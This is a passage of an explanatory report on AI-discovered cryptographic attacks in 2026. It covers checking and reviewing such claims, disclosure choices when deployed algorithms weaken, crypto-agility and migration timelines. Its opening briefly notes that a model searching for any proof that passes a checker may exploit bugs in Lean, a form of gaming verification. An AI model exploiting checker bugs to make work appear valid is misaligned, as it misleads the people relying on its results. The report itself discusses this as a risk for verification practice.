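An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The danger is greater when a model searches for anything that will pass the check, and Rute had warned that AI might exploit Lean's quirks in this way. A second, independent checker helps, and the Lean project notes that some of the bugs go undetected without one. But Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit separate bugs in two checkers.

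These problems are manageable, and machine checking still saves much human work. For the refutation of Simon's algorithm, reviewers can focus on whether the formal theorem describes the algorithm correctly instead of following every step of the proof. Nasr and Carlini estimate they could have produced their paper about ten times faster if software could have checked the attack without running it. For software to do this, cryptographers would first have to express their standard attack techniques in a formal language.

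### Paid reviewers and AI checkers

People would still have to judge whether the right theorem was proved and whether the estimate of the computing resources an attack needs is realistic. If a specialist charged $200 an hour, 300 hours of checking would cost $60,000, less than the roughly $100,000 of model use behind the AES result. AI companies could pay for this checking whenever they publish an attack that nobody can run. NIST or a research association should choose the reviewers and pay them the same fee whatever they conclude, to protect their independence. But paying for reviews would not quickly increase the number of specialists, and reviewing would leave them less time for their own research.

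AI models can also help check attacks. During the scrutiny of Simon's draft, Kirshanova reported that an AI-assisted analysis had found a possible bug in one of the two steps that others also doubted. This is a good use of a model, because a person can examine the specific error it reports. A model's failure to find errors is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that a clean AI review does not show that a scheme is secure.

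Nasr and Carlini designed the tests of the AES attack, asked a language model to carry them out, and published the code so that others could repeat the work. Models can check work poorly when people supervise them less. After complaints about poor AI-written reviews, the machine-learning conference ICLR reminded reviewers that they must disclose their use of language models and remain responsible for what the models write. A person should confirm any error a model finds in a reported attack before the community dismisses the claim, since a false refutation could lead people to overlook a real weakness.

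## What should happen when the weakened algorithm is already in use?

HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody used it. RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and ML-KEM already protect connections across the internet, so their designers cannot simply withdraw them. When Anthropic published the HAWK attack in July 2026, it suggested that researchers consider how to respond if a model found an attack with immediate real-world impact. It said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry, but it did not propose a procedure.

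This question came up twice before the end of the year. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA that nobody could carry out. Days later, it emerged that AI companies had also found weaknesses in older cryptography that protects the internet today, and had kept those weaknesses private.

### Why the rules for software bugs fit badly

Software security has a standard process called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a bug reports it privately to the company that makes the software and gives the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a patch. The researcher then publishes the details. The delay protects users while the company works on the patch, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report.

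The usual 90-day deadline for disclosing a software bug works because somebody can fix the bug quickly. The only real remedy for a flawed algorithm is to switch to a different one, which both ends of every connection have to support. Past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, roughly 40 to 80 times as long as that deadline.

The routine also depends on one organisation being responsible for the fix. The maker of a browser can fix a bug in that browser, but a flaw in RSA would affect browsers, banks, payment terminals and governments at once. A researcher who warned every affected company would be sharing the secret with thousands of people, and one who warned only a few would be choosing whose users to protect. NIST can retire a standard, but it cannot make a company in another country stop using it.

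Hints of a flaw are also more dangerous for an algorithm than for a large program. Learning that a large program contains a bug is of little use to an attacker, because every large program contains bugs. An algorithm has a short public specification, and often the main reason people don't attack it is that they expect to find nothing. Mythos Preview at first didn't search seriously for a better attack on AES for the same reason, and a credible report that one existed would have given it grounds to look.

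Finally, the harm from a flawed algorithm can be impossible to detect or undo. An attacker who computes a secret key from a public key never touches the victim's computers, so no log would record the attack. Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect encrypted traffic that somebody has already recorded.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic published four papers on its GitHub page. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "an internal research Claude model" discovered the results. AI models also wrote the accompanying machine-checked proofs.

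The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A module lattice is built from *k* blocks of *n* dimensions each, and the algorithm exploits an algebraic regularity that the blocks share. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside experts, reports that when *k* is fixed, the running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than the polynomial time of Shor's attack on RSA, but much more slowly than exponential time.

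An algorithm can have a better growth rate and still be useless at the sizes people use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an old attack takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>2</sup>:

| Block size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>1280</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>2048</sup> | 2<sup>2880</sup> |
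| 8,192 | 2<sup>4096</sup> | 2<sup>3380</sup> |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>32768</sup> | 2<sup>5120</sup> |

In this example, the new attack outperforms the old one only when *n* is in the thousands. Every version of ML-KEM and ML-DSA uses blocks of 256 dimensions. The larger versions gain security by adding more blocks, and the new algorithm has no comparable advantage as the number of blocks grows.

The review group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need against the smallest versions of both standards. Even on assumptions that favoured the attacker, 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The group called the scale "galactic" and noted that the best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, though they too are far beyond practical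 reach. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide for people who build these standards into software, Ryan (2026) likewise explained that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

Anthropic said the findings made it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. It still considers them among "the strongest public key algorithms available", according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, calls the lowered confidence fair but stresses the words "long term". Ben-Sasson recommends hash-based cryptography as a less patterned alternative to lattices, and runs StarkWare, a company whose technology relies on hash functions. This commercial interest in doubts about lattices makes the implied reassurance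 about the near term more credible.

The lowered confidence is reasonable even though the attack is impractical, because the result shows one way the regularity of structured lattices helps an attacker. The review group expects others to improve the attack soon. But a trillionfold improvement would remove only about 40 of the more than 1,000 bits, so a threat to the standards would require another substantial idea rather than ordinary refinements.

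The other three papers raised confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra regularity of structured ones. Schemes based on them are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. The review group considered all this "meaningful evidence" for the post-quantum security of mainstream unstructured schemes. The failed searches carry less weight than the theoretical results when there is no record of the effort behind the searches. The group asked AI companies to share such records in future, including what they tried and which systems they failed to break.

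The group also distinguished Anthropic's algorithm from other recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. Those attacks run in slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an old assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are.

### Two weeks of review and a weekend of rumours

Anthropic shared drafts of the papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The public heard nothing official in that time, but rumours spread.

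On Saturday 28 November, the Guardian described rumours of significant cryptographic findings at leading AI companies and noted that no company had confirmed any. Some of the speculation went much further than the lattice papers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such puzzles would defeat most encryption. Another rumour was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, which would break RSA.

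The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase replied the same day that it had seen no "specific, actionable information" about an immediate practical threat. This was an accurate account of the public evidence, although Coinbase had an obvious interest in calming its customers.

Steve Weis, an Anthropic researcher who had also announced the HAWK attack, introduced the Cryptography Incident Review Group on X that weekend. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found 21 members on its website. They came from industry and from universities and research institutions in the United States, Europe and Asia, and all served in a personal capacity. Their specialities included lattice-based cryptography and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else.

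The group exists to review advances in cryptanalysis and help organisations respond to possible breaks. It advises on disclosure, communication with affected parties and planning for cryptography that can withstand a failure. An Anthropic employee had introduced this panel for cryptographic emergencies while people were speculating about one, and on Sunday the website still listed its first statement as "Forthcoming". It was predictable that this would add to the rumours.

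Weis wrote on Sunday that the panel was independent and "not an Anthropic group", and that nobody should read the earlier post as an announcement. The panel had not said whether its work was related to AI. Its statement on Monday was about Anthropic's papers, which several members had received 13 days before Otto's report on the launch.

The group was independent enough to be useful. In its statement, it predicted stronger attacks and urged NIST to standardise more varied schemes even if they were somewhat less efficient, and neither point promoted Anthropic. But it relied on the company to send the papers, and a company could apparently withhold a result. The group did not explain on its website how it would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

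Two weeks of private review worked well for the papers. Journalists received an independent estimate of the computing resources the attack requires on the day of publication. In August, by contrast, readers of Daniel Simon's claimed quantum attack on lattices had waited nine days for a proof that the algorithm could not work. The delay was also safe, since nobody could use Anthropic's attack in the meantime. The review did not prevent exaggeration, and a cryptographer at the University of Auckland told News Wire that the result had been over-hyped.

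For two days, the papers seemed to explain the rumours. On 2 December, the US government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and disclosed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that these discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers. Nobody has established what the original rumours were based on, but anyone who concluded on Monday night that the companies had found only harmless theory was wrong.

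### Whom does each kind of disclosure protect?

In the joint statement, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

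They therefore chose a private warning followed by a vague public one. Researchers in that position have several other options, and each leaves somebody exposed:

| Option | Who benefits | Who is left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Organisations that can switch quickly, and researchers who can check the claim | Everyone who switches slowly, because attackers also get the method |
| Delay all disclosure | Everyone, for as long as nobody else finds the attack | Everyone who could have switched during the delay |
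| Warn governments and selected vendors | Government systems and the vendors' customers | Smaller vendors, users in other countries and volunteers who maintain free software |
| Prove the break but withhold the method | Everyone who can act on a credible warning | Slow organisations, if the proof prompts others to find the method |

Full publication is the best choice when nobody can run the attack, because attackers gain little and outsiders can look for mistakes. In 2024 a researcher named Chen published a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography, and reviewers quickly found a fatal error in its ninth step. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) praised this as a success for peer review. If Chen had shown the paper only to officials, they might have spent much longer preparing for an attack that did not work.

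Publishing an attack that runs on ordinary computers would be very different. Few organisations can discover such an attack, but many criminals could run a finished program, and most users would need years to move to another algorithm.

Delaying disclosure helps only if the attack stays secret. Suppose five other groups could find the same attack, and each has a 2% chance per month of doing so. If their chances are independent, there is about a 30% chance that none of them has found it after a year and a 9% chance after two years. Even if each group's monthly chance were only 0.5%, the attack would have about a 5% chance of staying secret for ten years, which is fairly quick for a transition.

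Nobody knows the true rates, but the evidence suggests they are not tiny. Several groups found attacks on HAWK in the same summer, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Silence also helps little unless people use the time to replace the algorithm, and they are unlikely to start without a warning.

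A private warning can protect many people through a few large companies. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so a change there reaches their visitors without the site owners doing anything. A hospital that runs its own servers or a programmer who maintains a free cryptography library gets no such help.

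Telling a government creates another problem, because a secret weakness is valuable to the NSA's codebreakers. The US uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the safety of people exposed to it. Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and national security, argues that the process does not weigh the two evenly. Users abroad have more reason to worry, since their governments may not have received the warning.

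Advance knowledge is also worth money. Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged after the week's warnings, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Anyone who was briefed privately before the warnings could have profited. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but the risk grows with each person briefed.

### Proving a break without revealing the method

Researchers who can run an attack could prove that it works without disclosing the method. An independent body would generate new key pairs, destroy the secret keys and publish the public keys. The researchers would then forge a signature under each public key on a message the body chooses. Anyone could verify the signatures quickly, but they would not reveal how the researchers had forged them. For an encryption scheme, the researchers could decrypt a set of test messages instead.

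This would give organisations much better evidence than a rumour or a vague statement. It would also show which key sizes were affected and reach users in every country at the same time. But it would confirm to rivals that a practical attack exists, which may be the hint they need. Researchers would have to judge whether the migration it prompted was worth the extra attention from attackers.

The test would not work for the lattice algorithm, because nobody can carry out a 302-digit number of quantum operations. Researchers with such an attack could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a valid machine-checked proof of its running time. That would take a lot of work, and they would have little reason not to publish an impractical attack.

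Researchers can use a simpler tool to show who found an attack first. They publish a hash of their paper, the short fingerprint described earlier, and release the paper later. The matching fingerprint proves that the text existed when the hash was published. It doesn't prove that the attack works, but it would let researchers delay publication without losing credit.

### More secrecy or less?

Government control has some support inside the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic had held back such work since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November, both at the NSA's request. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals for lasting restrictions would become formal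 requirements.

By contrast, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work in cryptography, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI cited the same article for the point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Constantin quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s failed.

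These arguments support continued research more clearly than they support immediate publication. In one statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Goldwasser's argument and refused to publish their methods. Those positions are consistent because researchers can keep looking for weaknesses without giving criminals a working attack. Even if a hostile state finds the method itself, withholding it still protects people from attackers who can't find it.

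Withholding the name of the affected algorithm is much harder to justify. Soghoian describes how quickly outsiders began to speculate about it. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the undisclosed discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, then reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do.

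No official had confirmed these accounts by 7 December. If they are right, official silence kept the algorithm's name from a determined attacker for only a few days, but organisations may be rushing to replace the wrong algorithm first if they are not. Official confirmation would give attackers more certainty than a rumour does, but ordinary users need that certainty too.

Secrecy also kept independent experts from reassuring people. After the lattice papers appeared, the review group could publish an estimate of the work an attack would take and advise people to continue with their plans. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the other weaknesses have promised to stay silent and could lose access to further information if they speak. A US official insisted that "the world is not ending" but gave no details that outsiders could check. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to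 a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly.

It would be better to warn the public without revealing the attack method. Researchers with a practical attack could give the details to a small international panel, which would publish the affected algorithms, the key sizes and an estimate of the resources the attack requires. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has members with the right expertise, though it would need clear rules and a way to keep the details secret.

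The panel would still have to decide when to release the method, and no date would suit everyone. A browser maker might need only a few months to switch to an algorithm it already supports, while the owner of a satellite with a fixed verification key might be unable to switch.

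## What does it take to replace an algorithm quickly?

Some organisations could replace a weakened algorithm within weeks, while others would have to replace the machines that use it. The difference comes mostly from design choices engineers made years before anyone found the weakness. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines crypto-agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in software, hardware, protocols and infrastructure while staying secure and keeping operations running. NIST's June 2026 update of this white paper uses the same definition.

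Agility includes being able to stop using an old algorithm, as well as supporting its replacement. Suppose a bank's servers can use both RSA and ML-DSA, but nobody knows which customers' software still needs RSA. The bank can't turn RSA off without cutting off an unknown number of customers, so it leaves RSA on, and an attacker who can break RSA can still exploit it.

Even adding an algorithm is harder than it looks. In Unmitigated Risk's *Crypto agility isn’t a checkbox—it’s an operational mindset*, an engineer who was responsible for cryptography in Windows in the early 2000s recalls that countries such as Austria and China wanted to add their own national ciphers by installing a single file. But every new algorithm needed exhaustive validation, involved performance trade-offs and risked violating protocol specifications.

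### What has to be in place

An organisation needs an inventory of where it uses cryptography before it can replace an algorithm. Barker and colleagues recommend listing applications, libraries, devices and protocols with their algorithms and key lengths, and ranking them by how critical the data is. This is slow work. *Crypto-Agility Is an Architecture Problem, Not a Library Swap*, by a consultant who leads such migrations, describes a project with more than 120,000 tasks in which just finding the algorithm choices, scattered across program code, configuration files and supplier specifications, took months. When the NSA told operators on 2 December to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, those with an up-to-date inventory could start removing them at once.

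Application code should also leave the choice of algorithm to a separate service. A payroll program, for example, would ask the service to sign a file, and the service would choose the algorithm from a policy set by an administrator. Changing the policy then changes the algorithm for every program that uses the service. The policy can also block new encryption with Triple DES, an obsolete cipher, while still allowing staff to decrypt old files. If a program calls RSA functions directly, adding ML-DSA to its library doesn't help until somebody rewrites the program. The consultant estimates that updating libraries is only about 5% of a post-quantum migration. Consultants have a financial interest in overstating the remaining work, but the article's long list of obstacles makes the general point believable.

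Protocols need a way to negotiate which algorithm to use. In TLS, which protects web connections, the browser lists the algorithms it supports and the server picks one. Engineers can therefore add a new algorithm while older software keeps using the old one. Barker and colleagues advise standards bodies to specify replacements well before they are needed. The secure email standard S/MIME, for example, introduced support for AES in 2004 and made it mandatory in 2010.

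Websites also need certificates, which are statements that a public key belongs to a site, signed by organisations called certificate authorities. Automated renewal replaces a site's certificate without anyone having to remember to do it. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, will cut its default certificate lifetime from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and offer options of 45 and 6 days, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026). If an authority with 64-day certificates stopped signing with a weak algorithm, the last of its old certificates would expire 64 days later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, maintains Certbot, a popular renewal tool. Portnoy and Warren (2026), in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, say the group is preparing its software to protect nearly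 50 million domains.

Many companies keep their most important secret keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without letting the key leave. A firmware update can add new algorithms to some modules, but others have their algorithms built into the chip. Even an updatable module can cause a long delay, because banks and government bodies often need independently validated modules, and the consultant puts revalidation after an update at 12 to 18 months. Buyers should therefore ask whether a module can be updated and when the supplier expects the new version to be validated.

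Somebody must have the authority to order the change. Barker and colleagues recommend naming a responsible official. They explain that server administrators are reluctant to disable an old algorithm because some customers might no longer be able to connect. Administrators get complaints if they disable it and are usually not blamed if they leave it on. The official therefore needs the power to accept some lost connections on the organisation's behalf. Web browsers kept supporting RC4, a flawed cipher, until the engineer Andrei Popov led a campaign against it.

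Finally, the organisation should rehearse replacing an algorithm. The white paper places regular testing of agility at the third of its four maturity levels. A useful exercise would be to switch a test system to a new algorithm, disable the old one and see what stops working. This could reveal a forgotten printer or payment link before an emergency, when it would cause much more trouble.

### Where agility stops

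A device often checks its own software against a public key when it starts. If the manufacturer stored that key in memory that nobody can rewrite, attackers can't replace it with their own, but no update can switch the device to another signature algorithm either. An industrial controller installed in 2015 may run until 2035 or 2040, and a new car may be on the road for 15 to 20 years. Barker and colleagues advise designers of such hardware to choose the most conservative version of each algorithm, since they can't change it later.

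Signed documents create a different problem because a property deed or a 30-year loan may need its signature for decades, while a web connection needs one for only a moment. Once someone can forge the old signatures, they can backdate a false contract to 2020, and a court could no longer rely on the signature to tell it from a real one. To prevent this, an archive has to add to each document a timestamp signed with a stronger algorithm before the old one is broken.

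New algorithms can also be too large for existing message formats. iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構* (2026) reports that substituting ML-DSA for today's signatures could push the data needed to open a typical web connection above 10 kilobytes, which would slow connections and cause some to fail. Let's Encrypt plans instead to use Merkle Tree Certificates, which let it sign a whole batch of certificates at once. Browsers obtain the batch information separately, so a website only has to send a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. In a comparison iThome reproduces, this proof takes 736 bytes, while the signatures for conventional certificates take 7,260. But the change requires redesigning web certificates, which is much more work than changing an algorithm.

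Partners may not be ready either. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard specify the algorithms that payment cards and terminals use. Even if a shop's software can switch algorithms easily, the shop can't change these, because a change would require new terminals and cards around the world. A company whose login provider or cloud supplier has not upgraded faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

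### How extra options can weaken security

When two computers negotiate an algorithm, they normally choose the best one they both support. In a downgrade attack, somebody who controls the network between them makes them choose a weak one. For example, a browser offers a strong algorithm and a weak one, and the attacker deletes the strong one. The server receives only the weak option and accepts it. The attacker then breaks the weak algorithm and reads the traffic.

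In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption. Some web servers still supported 512-bit keys from that period in 2015, when researchers published the Logjam attack. An attacker could trick such a server into using a 512-bit key with a browser that had asked for a strong one. After about a week of preparation, the attacker could work out the secret for an individual connection in around a minute. Both the browser and the server supported strong cryptography, so the server's owner could have prevented the attack by removing the old option.

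The standard defence is for both sides to confirm, before they exchange any data, that they saw the same negotiation messages. This check would catch an attacker who altered the list. But the check depends on an algorithm, and an attacker who can break that algorithm can forge the confirmation. Barker and colleagues therefore advise making the check's algorithm at least as strong as any the two sides might negotiate. They also recommend removing algorithms once NIST disallows them, because rarely used options add code that few people test.

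Signatures have a related weakness that negotiation checks can't fix. Suppose a shop's website moves to a strong signature algorithm, but browsers still trust a certificate authority that uses a weak one. An attacker who can forge that authority's signature can create a false certificate for the shop without the shop's own key, and browsers will accept it. The shop's customers remain exposed to this attack until their browsers stop accepting the weak algorithm.

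Google plans to give certificate authorities 102 days to replace keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome intends to stop trusting these keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site that still depends on one will then see a full-page warning. Google strongly encourages sites to replace their own P-256 keys too, but the deadline applies only to the authorities' keys. A forger who broke an authority's key could impersonate many sites at once.

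The deadline should be manageable for sites with automated renewal. If an authority switches to a new key by 15 December, the last 90-day certificates it signed with the old key will expire by 15 March, and ordinary renewals will replace them in time. Sites that install certificates by hand will need someone to notice the announcement.

### How long did past replacements take?

The closest precedents are MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions that certificate authorities used when signing certificates. An authority signs a short fingerprint of the certificate, which the hash function computes from the full text. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same fingerprint, the authority's signature on the harmless one is also valid for the malicious one.

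| Algorithm | Start of the clock | Removal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | First full collisions, August 2004 | Windows blocks most MD5 certificates by automatic update, February 2014 | 9½ years |
| SHA-1 | First attack on the full function, February 2005 | Major browsers reject SHA-1 certificates, early to mid-2017 | 12 years |
| SHA-1, all uses | As above | NIST's target for complete removal, end of 2030 | nearly 26 years |
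| Triple DES | AES becomes available as its successor, 2001 | NIST disallows it, 2024 | 23 years |
| P-256 authority keys in Chrome | Google's announcement, December 2026 | Planned for March 2027 | 102 days |

The delay in replacing MD5 did harm. In December 2008 researchers used MD5's weakness to create a false certificate authority that browsers trusted. The company whose certificates they exploited stopped signing with MD5 within hours, but software went on accepting old MD5 signatures for years. In 2012 investigators found that the spying program Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as Microsoft software. In July 2024 researchers published an attack on RADIUS, a protocol that controls access to many company networks and still relied on MD5.

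SHA-1's replacement was slower but caused less trouble on the web. The 2005 attack required far too much computation to run at the time. In 2006, NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Nobody published a collision until February 2017, when browsers were already dropping SHA-1 certificates. The slow replacement was acceptable because the attack took 12 years to become practical. AI cryptanalysis could shorten that interval, so organisations should not count on having as long again.

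These dates reflect both how quickly people could act and how quickly they chose to. For most of the time there was no firm deadline, and administrators lost nothing by keeping the old algorithm. Companies moved their plans forward once the US government issued its warning in December 2026. Cloudflare moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). These are still plans, and these companies have more engineers than a typical hospital or water company.

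### One weakened signature, three systems

A hypothetical water company uses the same signature scheme on its website, in its internal network and in the controllers at its pumping stations. Researchers publish an attack that weakens the scheme as much as Anthropic's attack weakened HAWK-512. Nobody can forge the company's signatures yet, because a million fast processors would need 75 years to recover a key. If someone made the attack another thousand times faster, the same processors would need about four weeks. The company decides to move to ML-DSA.

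The times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared company with an up-to-date inventory.

| System | Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Find the affected certificates | 1 day |
| | Test replacements with common browsers | 3–7 days |
| | Issue and install them | 1 day |
| | Revoke the old certificates and disable the old scheme | 1–5 days |
| Internal certificate authority | List everything that trusts it | 1–4 weeks |
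| | Update the hardware security module | 1–2 weeks |
| | Create a new master key before witnesses | 2–4 weeks |
| | Install the new public key on every computer and phone | 4–12 weeks |
| | Reissue certificates | 4–12 weeks |
| | Remove trust in the old key | 4–12 weeks |
| Pumping-station controller | Find the controllers and confirm that their keys are fixed | 2–8 weeks |
| | Isolate them from untrusted networks | 1–3 months |
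| | Choose, test and buy replacements | 6–18 months |
| | Install them at every site | 1–5 years |

The web server takes one to two weeks if a certificate authority offers ML-DSA certificates and browsers accept them. In early December 2026 the company would have had to wait. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gives early February 2027 as the target for general availability of its ML-DSA certificates, and the date depends partly on browser makers. Meanwhile, the company could use an older algorithm that the new attack doesn't affect. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. RSA would not resist a quantum computer, but switching to it would remove the weakened scheme.

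Replacing the algorithm in the company's internal certificate authority takes about 4 to 11 months. The authority issues certificates to staff laptops, servers and office equipment. The company must update all of these machines to trust the new master key before it removes the old one, or those it missed will lose their connections. It therefore spends most of the time finding and updating the last few machines. If the company needs a validated hardware module and the new firmware has not yet been validated, the total rises to roughly 15 to 28 months.

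The controllers take between about 20 months and 7 years. Each one uses its fixed key to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. All controllers of the same model share that key, so an attacker who recovered the matching secret key could sign malicious software for all of them. The company can't change the key, but it can make forged updates harder to deliver by blocking remote updates and routing the controllers' traffic through a gateway that checks updates with ML-DSA before passing them on. Barker and colleagues recommend such gateways for old systems that nobody can safely modify. A gateway would not stop an intruder who plugs a laptop directly into a controller, so the company would still need to replace the controllers, starting with the sites where a failure would do most damage.

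Preparation matters much more for the first two systems than for the third. Without an inventory, the one-day search for web certificates could take weeks, and the search for machines that trust the internal authority could take months. But good management can't make the controller's key replaceable, so the company needed to solve that problem when it bought the device.

### Is agility futile if AI is faster?

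*AI and the Futility of Crypto Agility*, published by HEQA, a company that sells quantum key distribution, argues that defenders can't keep up with attackers: "Attackers need hours. Infrastructure owners need years." Its example is the 60-hour search that found the HAWK attack. Criminals and hostile states will also have capable models, and they won't necessarily disclose what they find. Operators of critical infrastructure have to upgrade equipment from many suppliers, test it, get it recertified and keep the service running throughout. HEQA accepts that agility makes these upgrades less painful but says it won't make them fast enough.

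HEQA is right about how slow infrastructure can be to change, as the controllers show, but wrong about the hours. The resulting attack against HAWK-512 was impractical, as were Anthropic's published results on AES and structured lattices. By early December 2026, no AI company had published a practical attack on a widely deployed algorithm at full strength. HEQA also compares the time to discover a weakness with the time to replace the slowest equipment, whereas replacing the algorithm on the water company's web server takes only a week or two.

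The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed privately have strengthened HEQA's case since the summer, because outsiders can't judge how close those weaknesses are to a practical attack. The official assurance of no immediate and widespread threat doesn't rule out a narrower or later one.

The certificate vendor Keyfactor draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. Its *Mathematics* (2026) describes the claims and confirmed results that appeared over five weeks from 23 July and treats them as the strongest case for cryptographic agility. But the number of announcements is a poor guide to how often organisations will have to switch algorithms. HAWK was not in use, and reviewers refuted Daniel Simon's claimed quantum attack, so neither required anyone to switch.

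More frequent attacks would in fact make agility more valuable. Suppose that an algorithm lasts *L* years on average before someone finds a practical attack, and that an organisation then takes *R* years to replace it. If this repeats with each new algorithm, the organisation spends a share *R* / (*L* + *R*) of the time exposed:

| Average time until a practical attack | Exposed if replacement takes 5 years | Exposed if it takes 6 months |
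|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20% | 2% |
| 5 years | 50% | 9% |
| 1 year | 83% | 33% |

Faster replacement helps in every row, and the gap between the two columns grows as attacks become more frequent. It would become futile only if replacements failed about as quickly as organisations could install them, or if cryptographers ran out of replacements. Nothing published so far suggests that either is close to happening.

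The calculation assumes that the organisation learns of each attack as soon as it is discovered. HEQA's argument is strongest when that assumption fails, because nobody can respond to an attack that its discoverer keeps secret. Protection against such an attack has to be in place beforehand. One example is a hybrid scheme, which combines two algorithms so that an attacker must break both.

HEQA recommends quantum key distribution as the extra layer. Two sites exchange quantum signals, usually faint pulses of light, and measure how much an eavesdropper could have learned. If it is too much, they discard the key. The key's security depends on physics rather than on a mathematical problem being hard, although flaws in the equipment can still undermine it.

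This would not have helped with HAWK, which is a signature scheme. HEQA acknowledges that quantum key distribution doesn't provide signatures. The two sites also need an authenticated channel to rule out impostors. If they use signatures for that, they again depend on an algorithm that somebody might weaken.

The system also needs special equipment at both ends of a link, so ordinary phones and web customers can't use it. HEQA recommends it only for selected links, such as those between data centres, and wants post-quantum cryptography deployed everywhere else. It concludes that agility "remains necessary", which is a much weaker claim than the one in its title. A bank that bought HEQA's equipment for its most important links would still have to replace a weakened signature algorithm on its website, internal network and cash machines.

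## How can a system stay secure when one algorithm fails?

Even a well-prepared organisation needs weeks or months to replace an algorithm, so some protection must be in place before a weakness appears. Two days after the HAWK announcement, Mandich (2026) argued in *The Era of Mathematical Zero Days* that post-quantum security needs a change of architecture as well as better algorithms. A zero day is a software flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to fix it, and the title extends the term to flaws in mathematics. Mandich writes for Qrypt, which sells encryption products, but the reasoning doesn't depend on those products. Years of expert review can miss a flaw in a standard, just as they can in a candidate.

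The same idea predates the HAWK break. ITWeb's *What is quantum safe resilience* (2026), issued by the Johannesburg company Resilient Innovations on 14 July, advises organisations to build resilience into their architecture and to rehearse cryptographic failure alongside other disasters, mainly because a break in a widely used standard simultaneously compromises every system that relies on it.

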